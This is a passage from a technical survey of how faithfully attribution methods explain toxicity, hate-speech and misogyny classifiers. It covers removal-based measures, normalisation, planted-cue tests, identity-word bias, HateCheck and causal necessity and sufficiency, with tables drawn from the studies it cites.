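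Qureshi and colleagues compared four methods on HateXplain and on posts that mix Hindi and English. They measured the fall in confidence after removing the marked words, which is comprehensiveness for a single rationale. Each cell gives the result with top-k selection, followed by the result with a threshold.

| Method | Token F1, HateXplain | Fall in confidence, HateXplain | Fall in confidence, Hindi–English |
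|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.41 / 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.35 | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.41 / 0.45 |

On HateXplain, the best method depended on the measure. The words chosen by attention best matched those people had marked, but removing the words chosen by integrated gradients lowered the classifier's score the most.

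The classifiers in this comparison also differ, because Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate one for each attribution method, with a penalty when that method's scores differed from the human marks. A row with large falls may therefore reflect a classifier whose output is easy to change. The number of marked words could vary as well. The team tried values of k up to 25, which can cover an entire HateXplain post, but kept k below 10 for LIME. On the Hindi–English posts, changing the cut-off rule increased the fall for integrated gradients from 0.41 to 0.82, with almost no change in agreement with people. The most likely reason is that the threshold marked more words.

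LIME's poor results may also be due to Qureshi and colleagues giving it only 128 altered copies of each post. Bastings and colleagues had found it much less reliable with 100 copies than with 1,000.

### Misogyny classifiers

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, examined individual predictions instead of averages. They trained BERT to detect misogyny in English and Italian tweets. They then applied plain gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion, which measures the effect of hiding a word while varying the words around it. To test faithfulness, they erased one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted probability of misogyny.

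Their English classifier labelled "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Erasing "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 0.476, and erasing any other word changed it little. The attribution methods were compared on a scale where the absolute scores in a sentence sum to 1. SHAP gave "woman" 0.78 and Sampling-and-Occlusion gave it 0.52. Plain gradients gave it 0.27, barely more than the 0.25 for "smart", and integrated gradients gave it −0.20.

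The classifier also labelled "Ann is in the kitchen" as misogynous, with a probability of 0.53. Erasing "Ann" lowered the probability by 0.404, and erasing "kitchen" lowered it by 0.243. SHAP gave both words a score of 0.27, but integrated gradients gave both negative scores. Replacing "Ann" with "David" lowered the probability to 0.14, which confirms that the name mattered.

Explanations of this kind led to a useful check on the classifier. For one tweet about a boy, the methods highlighted a slur that usually refers to women. Attanasio and colleagues then looked at every test tweet containing the slur. The classifier's false-positive rate on those tweets was 93%, compared with 49% on the whole test set.

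The researchers recommend SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion, and advise against gradients and attention. For the sentence "You are a smart woman", the attention maps varied so much between layers and heads that no single pattern emerged. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because it consists of a few examples, some of which the researchers wrote themselves. They also judged plausibility by their own expectations.

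One of the Italian examples is less favourable to SHAP than they suggest. It begins with a vulgar two-word exclamation, which the classifier treats as a sign that the text is not misogynous. Erasing one word raised the probability of misogyny by 0.947, and erasing the other raised it by 0.797. SHAP gave the first word a score of −0.69 and the second −0.01. The classifier recognised the exclamation only when both words were present, but SHAP assigned nearly all the effect to one of them.

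### Do removal tests favour removal methods?

The two methods that Attanasio and colleagues recommend both work by hiding words, and so does their test. The overlap is exact for leave-one-out when the rationale is a single word. Its comprehensiveness is then that word's leave-one-out score, so no other method can choose a word that scores higher. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) mention the more general objection that a removal test is itself a kind of attribution method, and may measure how similar another method is to it.

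Despite this overlap, methods that remove words do not always score best. Qureshi and colleagues found that on HateXplain, removing the words picked by integrated gradients caused larger falls than removing those picked by LIME. Edin and colleagues tested eight methods on ordinary text classification, and on long Yelp reviews the highest comprehensiveness came from DecompX, which traces contributions through the layers of a transformer without removing words. The overlap is a problem when someone treats the score as a general measure of how well a method describes the classifier's reasoning, but not when they want to know whether a comment would have passed without certain words.

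One can also skip attribution and search directly for the set of words with the best score. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, ran ten such searches in parallel. Each starts from a random set of words, tries a similar set, and moves to it only if the score improves. With a limit of about 1,000 runs of the classifier per explanation, the method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.728 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, compared with 0.520 for LIME. Even trying random sets and keeping the best gave better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons.

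The search makes sense if the measures capture what the user wants from an explanation. But a high score is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness, because the software chose the words to maximize that score. The search could also find fragments that produce a strange output only because the classifier has never seen anything like them.

### Texts unlike the training data

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people wrote. Removing words can leave text that resembles a real comment, such as "You stupid", but removing half the words from a longer comment can leave "because and the of people". If the output then changes, the removed words may have been important, or the classifier may be reacting to the broken text.

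Hase and colleagues reject the simplest version of this objection. They argue that, for a particular trained classifier, there is no doubt that replacing the words caused the output to change. A classifier that had seen such fragments in training might have responded differently, but it would not be the classifier being tested.

Their own objection is that importance scores may not mean what readers expect. Readers assume that a word is important because of something the classifier learned from data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output also depends on the random starting weights and other training choices. Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token always leaves a lone mask token, an input that never appeared in training. Every importance score therefore depends on an output that the training data did little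 to determine.

The same thing could happen to the toy classifier. It gives "You" a 0.047 probability of being toxic, so a rationale that marks both insults in "You stupid idiot" has a comprehensiveness of 0.946. If the training data had never included a comment without content words, a neural network trained from a different random initialization might give "You" a probability of 0.9. Comprehensiveness would then drop to 0.093, even though the network classified real comments just as well.

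Hase and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when tokens are removed in different ways. They trained BERT and RoBERTa from ten random starts on two datasets, one of film-review sentences and one of sentence pairs, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. Accuracy fell least when they hid the tokens from the network's attention or replaced them with mask tokens. It often fell further when they deleted tokens or replaced them with zero vectors. With BERT on film reviews, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging over words that a language model might put in the gap was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

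### Training the classifier on masked text

Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. For every text in a batch, they add a copy with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random, and give the copy the same label. This reduced accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice between mask tokens, deletion and the other replacements made almost no difference.

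The extra training also changed the faithfulness scores. The table gives sufficiency scores on the sentence pairs, and lower scores are better. Anchors is a method that looks for a small set of words that almost always determines the prediction.

| Method | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.119 | 0.310 |
| LIME | 0.200 | 0.271 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.438 | 0.329 |
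| Parallel search | −0.017 | 0.142 |

Anchors beats LIME on the ordinary classifier but loses on the other classifier, so unnatural inputs can affect which method looks more faithful. The negative value for parallel search also disappears. Hase and colleagues think ordinary classifiers make the measures easier to optimise because fragments that push the probability to 0 or 1 are easier to find. This supports the suspicion that some negative sufficiency values come from unnatural input rather than distracting context.

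A platform cannot use masked training to test the classifier it already runs, since the retrained classifier may rely on different words. The incomplete copies also keep their original labels, so "You" is labelled "toxic" if it came from "You stupid idiot". If half the training comments were toxic, a classifier would probably learn to give such fragments a probability near 0.5. Removing every insult would then lower the probability by about 0.5, not 0.946, even though the rationale was complete.

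### Testing the words that people marked

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied the two measures to human rationales on six datasets. One contains about 116,000 Wikipedia comments with labels for personal attacks. In 1,049 of these comments, people had marked every personal attack they could find. They marked about 35% of the words in comments labelled as attacks and under 5% in the rest.

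Human rationales often scored poorly, and their scores varied by classifier. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, than for logistic regression or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). Their comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa, at 0.3 to 0.5. The measures cannot show whether a poor score arose because people missed relevant words or because the classifier used words it should have ignored.

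In one Wikipedia comment, the human rationale included one personal attack and left out another. Its sufficiency was 0, because the marked attack alone was enough for the decision, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.001, because the unmarked attack was also enough. A researcher who looked only at comprehensiveness would have wrongly concluded that the marked words were irrelevant.

To find out how common such redundancy is, Carton and colleagues randomly removed words from the human rationales, from none to all in steps of 5%, and recalculated both measures. When words are redundant, sufficiency worsens slowly, because the words still marked are enough for the decision, while comprehensiveness falls quickly, because any insult left in the comment keeps the decision the same. The personal attacks and both sets of film reviews showed this pattern. On the three datasets where the classifier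 had to relate a text to a claim or question, the marked words tended to depend more on one another.

The measures work worst on comments that are not attacks. People marked nothing in "makes sense. have a good one", which is the right answer. RoBERTa also predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so the empty rationale had a nearly perfect sufficiency of 0.029. Its comprehensiveness, however, was 0. The decision was based on the absence of an attack, which marked words cannot show. Averaging over toxic and non-toxic posts therefore mixes useful scores with nearly meaningless ones.

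### Adjusting for the classifier's confidence

The probability for an empty text also limits how far removal can lower the output. Marking the insult in "You idiot" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.684, while marking both insults in "You stupid idiot" gives 0.946. Both rationales contain every word that raised the score, and the difference comes only from the classifier's confidence.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the difference between the full text and an empty one, $\varnothing$:

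$$\text{comp}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{f(x) - f(x \setminus r)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{suff}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{f(r) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}$$

Normalisation limits both scores to the range from 0 to 1 and makes higher better for both. Both complete rationales score 1 on each measure. Marking only "idiot" in "You stupid idiot" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.28 and a sufficiency of 0.72. On the Wikipedia comments, rationales for "no attack" had appeared successful before normalisation, but afterwards they were barely more informative than an empty text.

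Normalised scores can still depend on how long a classifier is trained. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness sometimes kept changing substantially. Carton and colleagues warn that these changes could determine the result of a close comparison between two classifiers or two methods.

Edin and colleagues found that the scores also depend on properties of the classifier other than its confidence. They compared two linear models with four inputs, all set to 1. One has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1 for the full input and 0 for an empty one, so the correction by Carton and colleagues does not change the scores. Removing inputs in order of weight lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For the second, the average is 0.90.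 The explanation is exactly right in both cases, but it scores higher for the model that depends mainly on one input.

Comprehensiveness also depends on how inputs interact. When a model needs only one of two inputs, as the toy classifier that counts insults once does, removing them one at a time has little effect. In two other small models, the highest possible average comprehensiveness is 0.6 when either input in a pair is enough and 0.925 when both are necessary. Explanations of a classifier that recognises many different insults could therefore look less faithful than explanations of one that relies on a single word.

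Edin and colleagues normalise by the lowest and highest averages that any order of removal can produce for the same text and classifier:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Finding these limits exactly requires trying every possible order, so for longer texts the software keeps only the most promising orders at each step. When it keeps five, finding both limits for a 23-token post takes about 2,600 runs of the classifier, which is practical. But classifiers trained on one set of news articles needed 1,000 orders for stable results.

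On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible average was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so an average of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Across five datasets, normalising often changed which classifier appeared to have the more faithful explanations. It changed the ranking of attribution methods on a single classifier much less, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 between the results before and after normalising.

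Comparing attention and LIME on the same BERT classifier is therefore fairly safe without normalising. The comparison by Qureshi and colleagues is less safe because each method has its own classifier. Eilertsen and colleagues found that comprehensiveness dropped after training attention on human marks, but this result also compares two classifiers, so the same caution applies.

### Removing part of a word

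Both measures treat a word with a score of 0.9 the same as a word with a score of 0.3 if both make the cut-off. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed soft versions that avoid the cut-off. They set a random part of each word's embedding to zero, and the size of that part depends on the word's score. If a word has a score of 0.9, soft comprehensiveness removes about 90% of its embedding, while soft sufficiency keeps about 90%.

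*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes the soft versions as more robust than the ordinary ones. It also divides every score by the result for random importance scores, so a value above 1 means better than chance. This builds the control into the measure. The input is still unnatural, though, because a partly erased embedding doesn't correspond to any word.

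The ordinary and soft versions can lead to different conclusions on hate speech. Muscato and colleagues report both for two BERT classifiers trained on HateXplain with human rationales. One learns to match its attention to the human marks, and the other first learns to predict hidden marks.

| Measure | Attention trained on marks | Hidden marks predicted first |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.417 | 0.479 |
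| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.442 | 0.652 |
| Sufficiency | −0.013 | 0.067 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.283 | 0.145 |

On English comments, the classifier with trained attention did better than the other on ordinary sufficiency but worse on soft sufficiency. On Portuguese comments, it did better on all four measures. The mixed result in English may partly reflect how each classifier distributes its attention. When nearly all the weight falls on one or two words, soft sufficiency erases most of every other word, including insults that an ordinary rationale of fixed length would have kept.

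## Testing explanations against causes known in advance

A low faithfulness score on ordinary text can mean that an attribution method chose the wrong words, or that the test fails to detect the right ones. It is impossible to tell which from the score alone, because nobody knows how much each word affected the network's output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) addresses this problem for sentiment by deleting the only positive or negative word from a sentence. Deleting a positive word should lower the output, so if a test shows no change, the test itself is suspect. Sentences with two such words are unsuitable because the second would preserve the sentiment.

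To test explanations of toxicity classifiers against a known cause, researchers can plant an artificial cue that determines the label, or they can study words such as "gay" and "Muslim", which many classifiers wrongly treat as signs of toxicity.

### Planting a cue

The planted-cue figures given earlier for gradients, LIME and integrated gradients come from a protocol by Bastings and colleagues. It has five steps:

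1. Choose a rule that ties artificial tokens to the label. In the simplest rule, the token #1 means "toxic" and #0 means "non-toxic". Neither token occurs in the original data.
2. Draw comments at random from the training data, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label by the rule, whatever the comment says. Adding these comments to the originals makes the training set 20% larger.
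3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and a second, with the same architecture, on the original data.
4. Test both on new comments that all contain the cue.
5. Run each attribution method on the first classifier, and check whether the planted tokens get the highest scores.

"You stupid idiot" might become "You #0 stupid idiot", with the label "non-toxic". A classifier can only get this right by relying on #0.

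The fourth step confirms that the cue causes the classifier's predictions. Across three datasets and three kinds of rule, the classifiers trained on mixed data were right on at least 99.7% of the comments with cues. Those trained on the original data were right on 50%, which is chance, so no other words in the comments predicted the label. Bastings and colleagues also checked that the planted cues had not made the classifiers much worse on ordinary comments. BERT's accuracy on Wikipedia comments was 93.2% without the cues and dropped by an average of 0.2 points with them. That check is not very demanding, because only 9% of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that called every comment harmless would be right about 91% of the time.

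The three kinds of rule are:

- **Single token.** The presence of #0 or #1 fixes the label.
- **Token in context.** #0 or #1 fixes the label only if another artificial token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first fixes the label.

The last two rules imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. Classifiers trained on film reviews, for example, learn to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. The "3" means nothing by itself. For these rules, the researchers also inserted just one of the two tokens into some ordinary comments and left the labels unchanged, so that neither token alone would become a cue.

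They used two measures. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that belong to the cue, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the cue:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{cue}(x)\,|}{k}$$

$D$ is the set of test comments. Mean rank is how far down the list of scores one has to go, on average, to find every token in the cue. If the cue is an ordered pair of #0 and #1, and an attribution method ranks the tokens of a comment in the order #1, "the", "you", #0, then the precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 4. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

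### Which methods found the cue

The table gives the precision on Wikipedia comments. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each comment, and integrated gradients explained the logit.

| Method and setting | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient of the logit, mean | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
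| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline (BERT) or unknown-word baseline (LSTM) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| LIME, deletion | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

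The L2 norm of the gradient was the best method for BERT, where it found nearly every cue, but among the worst for the LSTM, where it ranked the single-token cue first in only 37% of comments. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline worked well for the LSTM and poorly for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

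With BERT, LIME found the token in every comment when the rule depended on one token, but its precision dropped to 0.59 when the rule depended on two. The mean rank was 77, so one of the two tokens was often far down the list. A developer who looked at the top few words would have seen half of the rule and might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The gradient norm has an advantage over the other methods because it is never negative, so it cannot give the cue the wrong sign. Methods with positive and negative scores rank words from those that most support the prediction to those that most oppose it, so a cue with an extreme score of the wrong sign lands at the bottom.

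These results seem to contradict Attanasio and colleagues, who advised against using gradients to explain BERT misogyny classifiers. But in their example "You are a smart woman", plain gradients ranked "woman" first, and Attanasio and colleagues objected to how small the margin was. The planted-cue test would count this as a success because it scores only how the words are ranked.

### From planted tokens to natural words

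Failure on this test is more informative than success. If a method cannot find a token that determines the label by itself, there is little reason to trust it to find a weaker cue. Success shows only that the method can find the same kind of cue in the same kind of network, and a platform would want to know more than that.

The rule for a planted token has no exceptions, whereas "stupid" also appears in harmless comments and is only one of many insults. The protocol also doesn't test cases where either of two insults would be enough to make a comment toxic, because both of its two-token rules require both tokens. A method could therefore pass every test and still miss both insults in "You stupid idiot". The protocol could be extended with a rule in which either of two tokens determines the label, and this would probably be the most useful extension for toxicity.

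The protocol tests an attribution method on a newly trained classifier, so the result may not hold for the classifier that a platform runs. The gap between BERT and the LSTM suggests that the two classifiers should at least have the same architecture. All the figures come from a single training run, which makes differences of a few points unreliable.

### Why classifiers react to identity words

Some natural words are almost like planted cues because they are associated with one label in the training data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) examined a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

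These percentages imply a strong association between "gay" and toxicity. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, toxic comments containing "gay" made up 0.29% of it (3% of 9.6%). All comments containing "gay" made up 0.5%, so more than half of them were toxic. By the same calculation, about 19% of comments containing "muslim" and 6% of those containing "heterosexual" were toxic.

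A classifier that treats "gay" as evidence of toxicity will therefore make fewer mistakes on data like this. Suppose the toy classifier learns a weight of 3.3 for the word. It then gives "I am a gay man" a logit of 0.3 and a probability of 0.574, so it flags the sentence at a threshold of 0.5. Enough harmless examples of the word would train the classifier to use the surrounding words instead, but Dixon and colleagues point out that the training data contained too few such examples.

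To correct this, they added 4,620 texts containing the affected words to the training data. The texts came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 texts confirmed this for 99.5%. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting 51 identity terms into toxic and non-toxic templates. For each term, they measured how far its false-positive rate was from the overall rate. The sum of these differences fell by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia texts raised it slightly, to 77.7, so the improvement did not come from having more data. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

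This reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) used real comments labeled for identity references, instead of templates, to look for subtler bias in public classifiers. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

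### HateCheck

Ordinary test data can hide this reliance because its comments have the same imbalance as the training comments. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses short test sentences with unambiguous labels. Its 29 tests target weaknesses identified through a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Most sentences come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups. Five annotators checked each sentence, with a kappa of 0.93, and 3,728 remained after the researchers removed doubtful ones.

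Many tests pair a hateful sentence with a similar one that isn't hateful, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants". A classifier that reacts to the word "immigrants" will flag both. The table shows the share of sentences that each of four systems classified correctly. The two BERT models were trained on different collections of tweets, Davidson and Founta, each named after its first author.

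| Test | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements about a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Positive statements about a group | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 100% |
| All hateful sentences | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |

SiftNinja, a commercial service, scored perfectly on the harmless statements because it flagged almost nothing. Perspective handled neutral statements well in December 2020, but it wrongly flagged nearly half of the positive ones. It also correctly classified only 3.8% of sentences that negate hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapts most of the tests to ten languages.

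Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result on one test shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness. A bad result shows that it makes a particular mistake, but gives only indirect evidence of why. A classifier that flags "I love immigrants" might be reacting to the word "immigrants", or it might treat any strong emotion about people as hateful. Attribution scores could help to separate these explanations, and HateCheck can test whether they do.

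### Causal necessity and causal sufficiency

Most attribution methods give each word one score. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, argue that a single score mixes two meanings of importance. A word can matter because the decision would change without it, or because the decision would stay the same as long as the word remained. They measure the first as causal necessity and the second as causal sufficiency. A higher value means the word is more necessary or sufficient, unlike rationale sufficiency, where a low value is good.

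The word "women" should be necessary for a classifier to flag "I hate women" as hate speech, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not be sufficient, because mentioning women is not hateful. A single high score for "women" could come from a good classifier or from one that flags every mention of women.

The method rewrites the comment many times. Each time, it masks a random set of words, and a language model fills each gap with one to seven tokens. To measure a word's necessity, the method always replaces that word, along with some of the others. To measure its sufficiency, the method always keeps the word and replaces others. The classifier then labels each altered copy.

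Let $k_c$ be the number of words replaced in copy $c$, and $n$ the number of words in the comment. If $R_i$ is the set of copies that replace word $i$ and $K_i$ the set that keep it, the two scores are roughly

$$\text{necessity}_i = \frac{\sum_{c \in R_i} \frac{1}{k_c}\,[c \text{ not flagged}]}{\sum_{c \in R_i} \frac{1}{k_c}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}_i = \frac{\sum_{c \in K_i} \frac{1}{n-k_c}\,[c \text{ flagged}]}{\sum_{c \in K_i} \frac{1}{n-k_c}}$$

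The brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A copy counts most toward necessity when word $i$ is the only word replaced, and most toward sufficiency when word $i$ is the only original word left.

The table uses "I hate women" as its example, with six copies of it and three imaginary classifiers. All three classifiers flag the original. The first two copies are among those that Balkır and colleagues report from their language model, and the other four are invented.

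| Altered copy | Words replaced | Good classifier | Flags any "women" | Flags any "hate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate surprises" | "women" | not flagged | not flagged | flagged |
| "I hate crying" | "women" | not flagged | not flagged | flagged |
| "I like oranges" | "hate", "women" | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
| "I respect women" | "hate" | not flagged | flagged | not flagged |
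| "We hate women" | "I" | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| "A book about women" | "I", "hate" | not flagged | flagged | not flagged |
| **Necessity of "women"** | | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Sufficiency of "women"** | | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Neither score alone is enough to distinguish the classifiers. Necessity is 1 for both the good classifier and the one that flags any mention of women, while sufficiency is 0.25 for both the good classifier and the one that flags "hate". Leave-one-out would also fail to distinguish the good classifier from the one that flags any mention of women, because deleting "women" leaves "I hate", which neither flags.

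The language model used to fill the gaps affects which words look important. Balkır and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 130,000 posts labelled neutral. A model trained on every kind of post might complete a sentence about Muslims with something hateful. The classifier would be right to flag the result, but "Muslims" would look responsible for a decision that the new words caused. The researchers also tried BERT, but it mostly produced a few very common words. BERT is also good at guessing masked words, so it often restores a predictable word, which then looks unimportant even if it mattered.

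Natural replacements avoid some of the unnatural input that removal tests create, and a user can read the copies to judge whether they are sensible. Some are not, and quality tends to fall as the number of gaps grows. The method is also slow. Generating 66,120 copies for 120 test sentences took about six hours on an ordinary processor. Using mask tokens instead was faster and left sufficiency almost unchanged, but it lowered necessity. For one classifier, the necessity of "women" dropped from 0.54 to 0.19.

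### Whether the scores predicted mistakes

Balkır and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers, one to detect hate speech and one to detect abuse in general, on each of three datasets: Founta, Davidson, and Vidgen (a collection of Reddit posts). They computed both scores for "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful HateCheck sentences. They then checked whether high sufficiency went with more false alarms on the neutral and positive statements about the same groups.

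| Classifier | Sufficiency, "women" | Harmless statements flagged | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | Harmless statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

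The scores closely match the error rates, with a correlation of 0.95 over the twelve pairs. The correlation is 0.76 for the average SHAP scores of the same words and 0.62 for LIME. SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same score in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, though the first flagged 78% of harmless statements about Muslims and the second 22%. LIME gave "Muslims" a score of about zero in the Davidson hate classifier, which also flagged 78% of these statements.

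Twelve pairs from six classifiers are not much evidence, and part of the correlation comes from the large difference between the two groups. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because sufficiency is largely the rate at which a classifier flags mostly harmless text containing the word, which is very close to what the HateCheck statements measure. SHAP and LIME were not designed to predict errors on other sentences. Still, the scores came from explanations of hateful sentences that the classifiers had got right, and a developer could have used them to anticipate mistakes on other sentences.

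Necessity was a weaker predictor. If identity words have low necessity for a classifier, it should also flag abuse aimed at individuals, such as "You make me sick", and at objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. This held for the classifiers with the lowest and highest average necessity. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", and flagged 72% of the abuse against individuals and 37% of the abuse against objects. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest, 0.96 and 0.97, and flagged none of either. But the Vidgen abuse classifier, at 0.82 for both words, flagged 61% of the abuse against individuals, while the Founta hate classifier, at 0.82 and 0.89, flagged only 15%. Flagging an insult to an individual is a mistake only for a classifier meant to detect hate speech.

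### Training a classifier to rely less on identity words

Once explanations have revealed a reliance on identity words, a developer can delete the words, as described earlier, or penalise their attribution scores. Kennedy and colleagues did both. They computed the scores with Sampling-and-Occlusion, using a language model to vary the words around each identity word. Because the calculation is differentiable, they could add the squared scores of 25 identity words to the quantity that training minimises:

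$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

$S$ is the list of identity words, $\phi(w)$ is the score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried a simpler penalty based on plain occlusion, which masks the word without resampling its context. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated most of the experiments with the original code. The table gives F1 on Gab posts and accuracy on the *New York Times* articles, in per cent.

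| Training | F1, original | Articles, original | F1, replication | Articles, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Sampling-and-Occlusion, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Sampling-and-Occlusion, $\alpha$ = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Plain occlusion, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |

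Deleting the words reduces false alarms on the articles but makes hate speech harder to detect, since some posts are hateful only because of whom they are about. In the original experiments, the strong penalty was as accurate on the articles as deletion and lost only about a point of F1. The weak penalty improved both accuracy on the articles and F1. In the replication, the weak penalty again improved both, but its four-point gain on the articles is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

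Results on a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, were less consistent. Kennedy and colleagues reported that the strong penalty raised accuracy on articles from 92.3% to 95.4%. Purohit and colleagues found a small drop, from 91.9% to 90.9%. With this dataset, the ordinary classifier was already right on most articles, so the penalty had fewer errors to correct.

The explanations also changed after training with the penalty. In the ranking of words by average importance, "muslim" fell 1,855 places and "jews" fell 773. Words such as "traitor" and "poisoned" moved up, which suggests that the classifier was using more of the hostile language around the group names. But "stayed" and "ought", which have no obvious connection with hate speech, also entered the top 20, so preventing the classifier from relying on certain words does not ensure that it learns better ones.

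### When a highlight falls on an identity word

If an attribution method highlights "Muslim" in a harmless comment, the highlight alone doesn't show whether the method picked the wrong word or correctly identified a bias in the classifier. In a hateful comment, there is a third possibility, that the classifier is right to use the word. Even a good hate speech classifier has to use "women" to classify "I hate women" as hate speech.

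Changing the highlighted word and running the classifier again usually shows whether the highlight or the classifier is wrong. In the toy classifier with a weight of 3.3 for "gay", replacing "gay" with "tall" in "I am a gay man" lowers the probability from 0.574 to 0.047, so the highlight is correct and the classifier is at fault. If the probability had stayed near 0.574, the highlight would probably have been wrong. For a hateful comment, a fall in probability shows only that the word contributed. To find out whether the classifier also reacts to the word in harmless sentences, one has to test it in such sentences, as HateCheck and causal sufficiency do.

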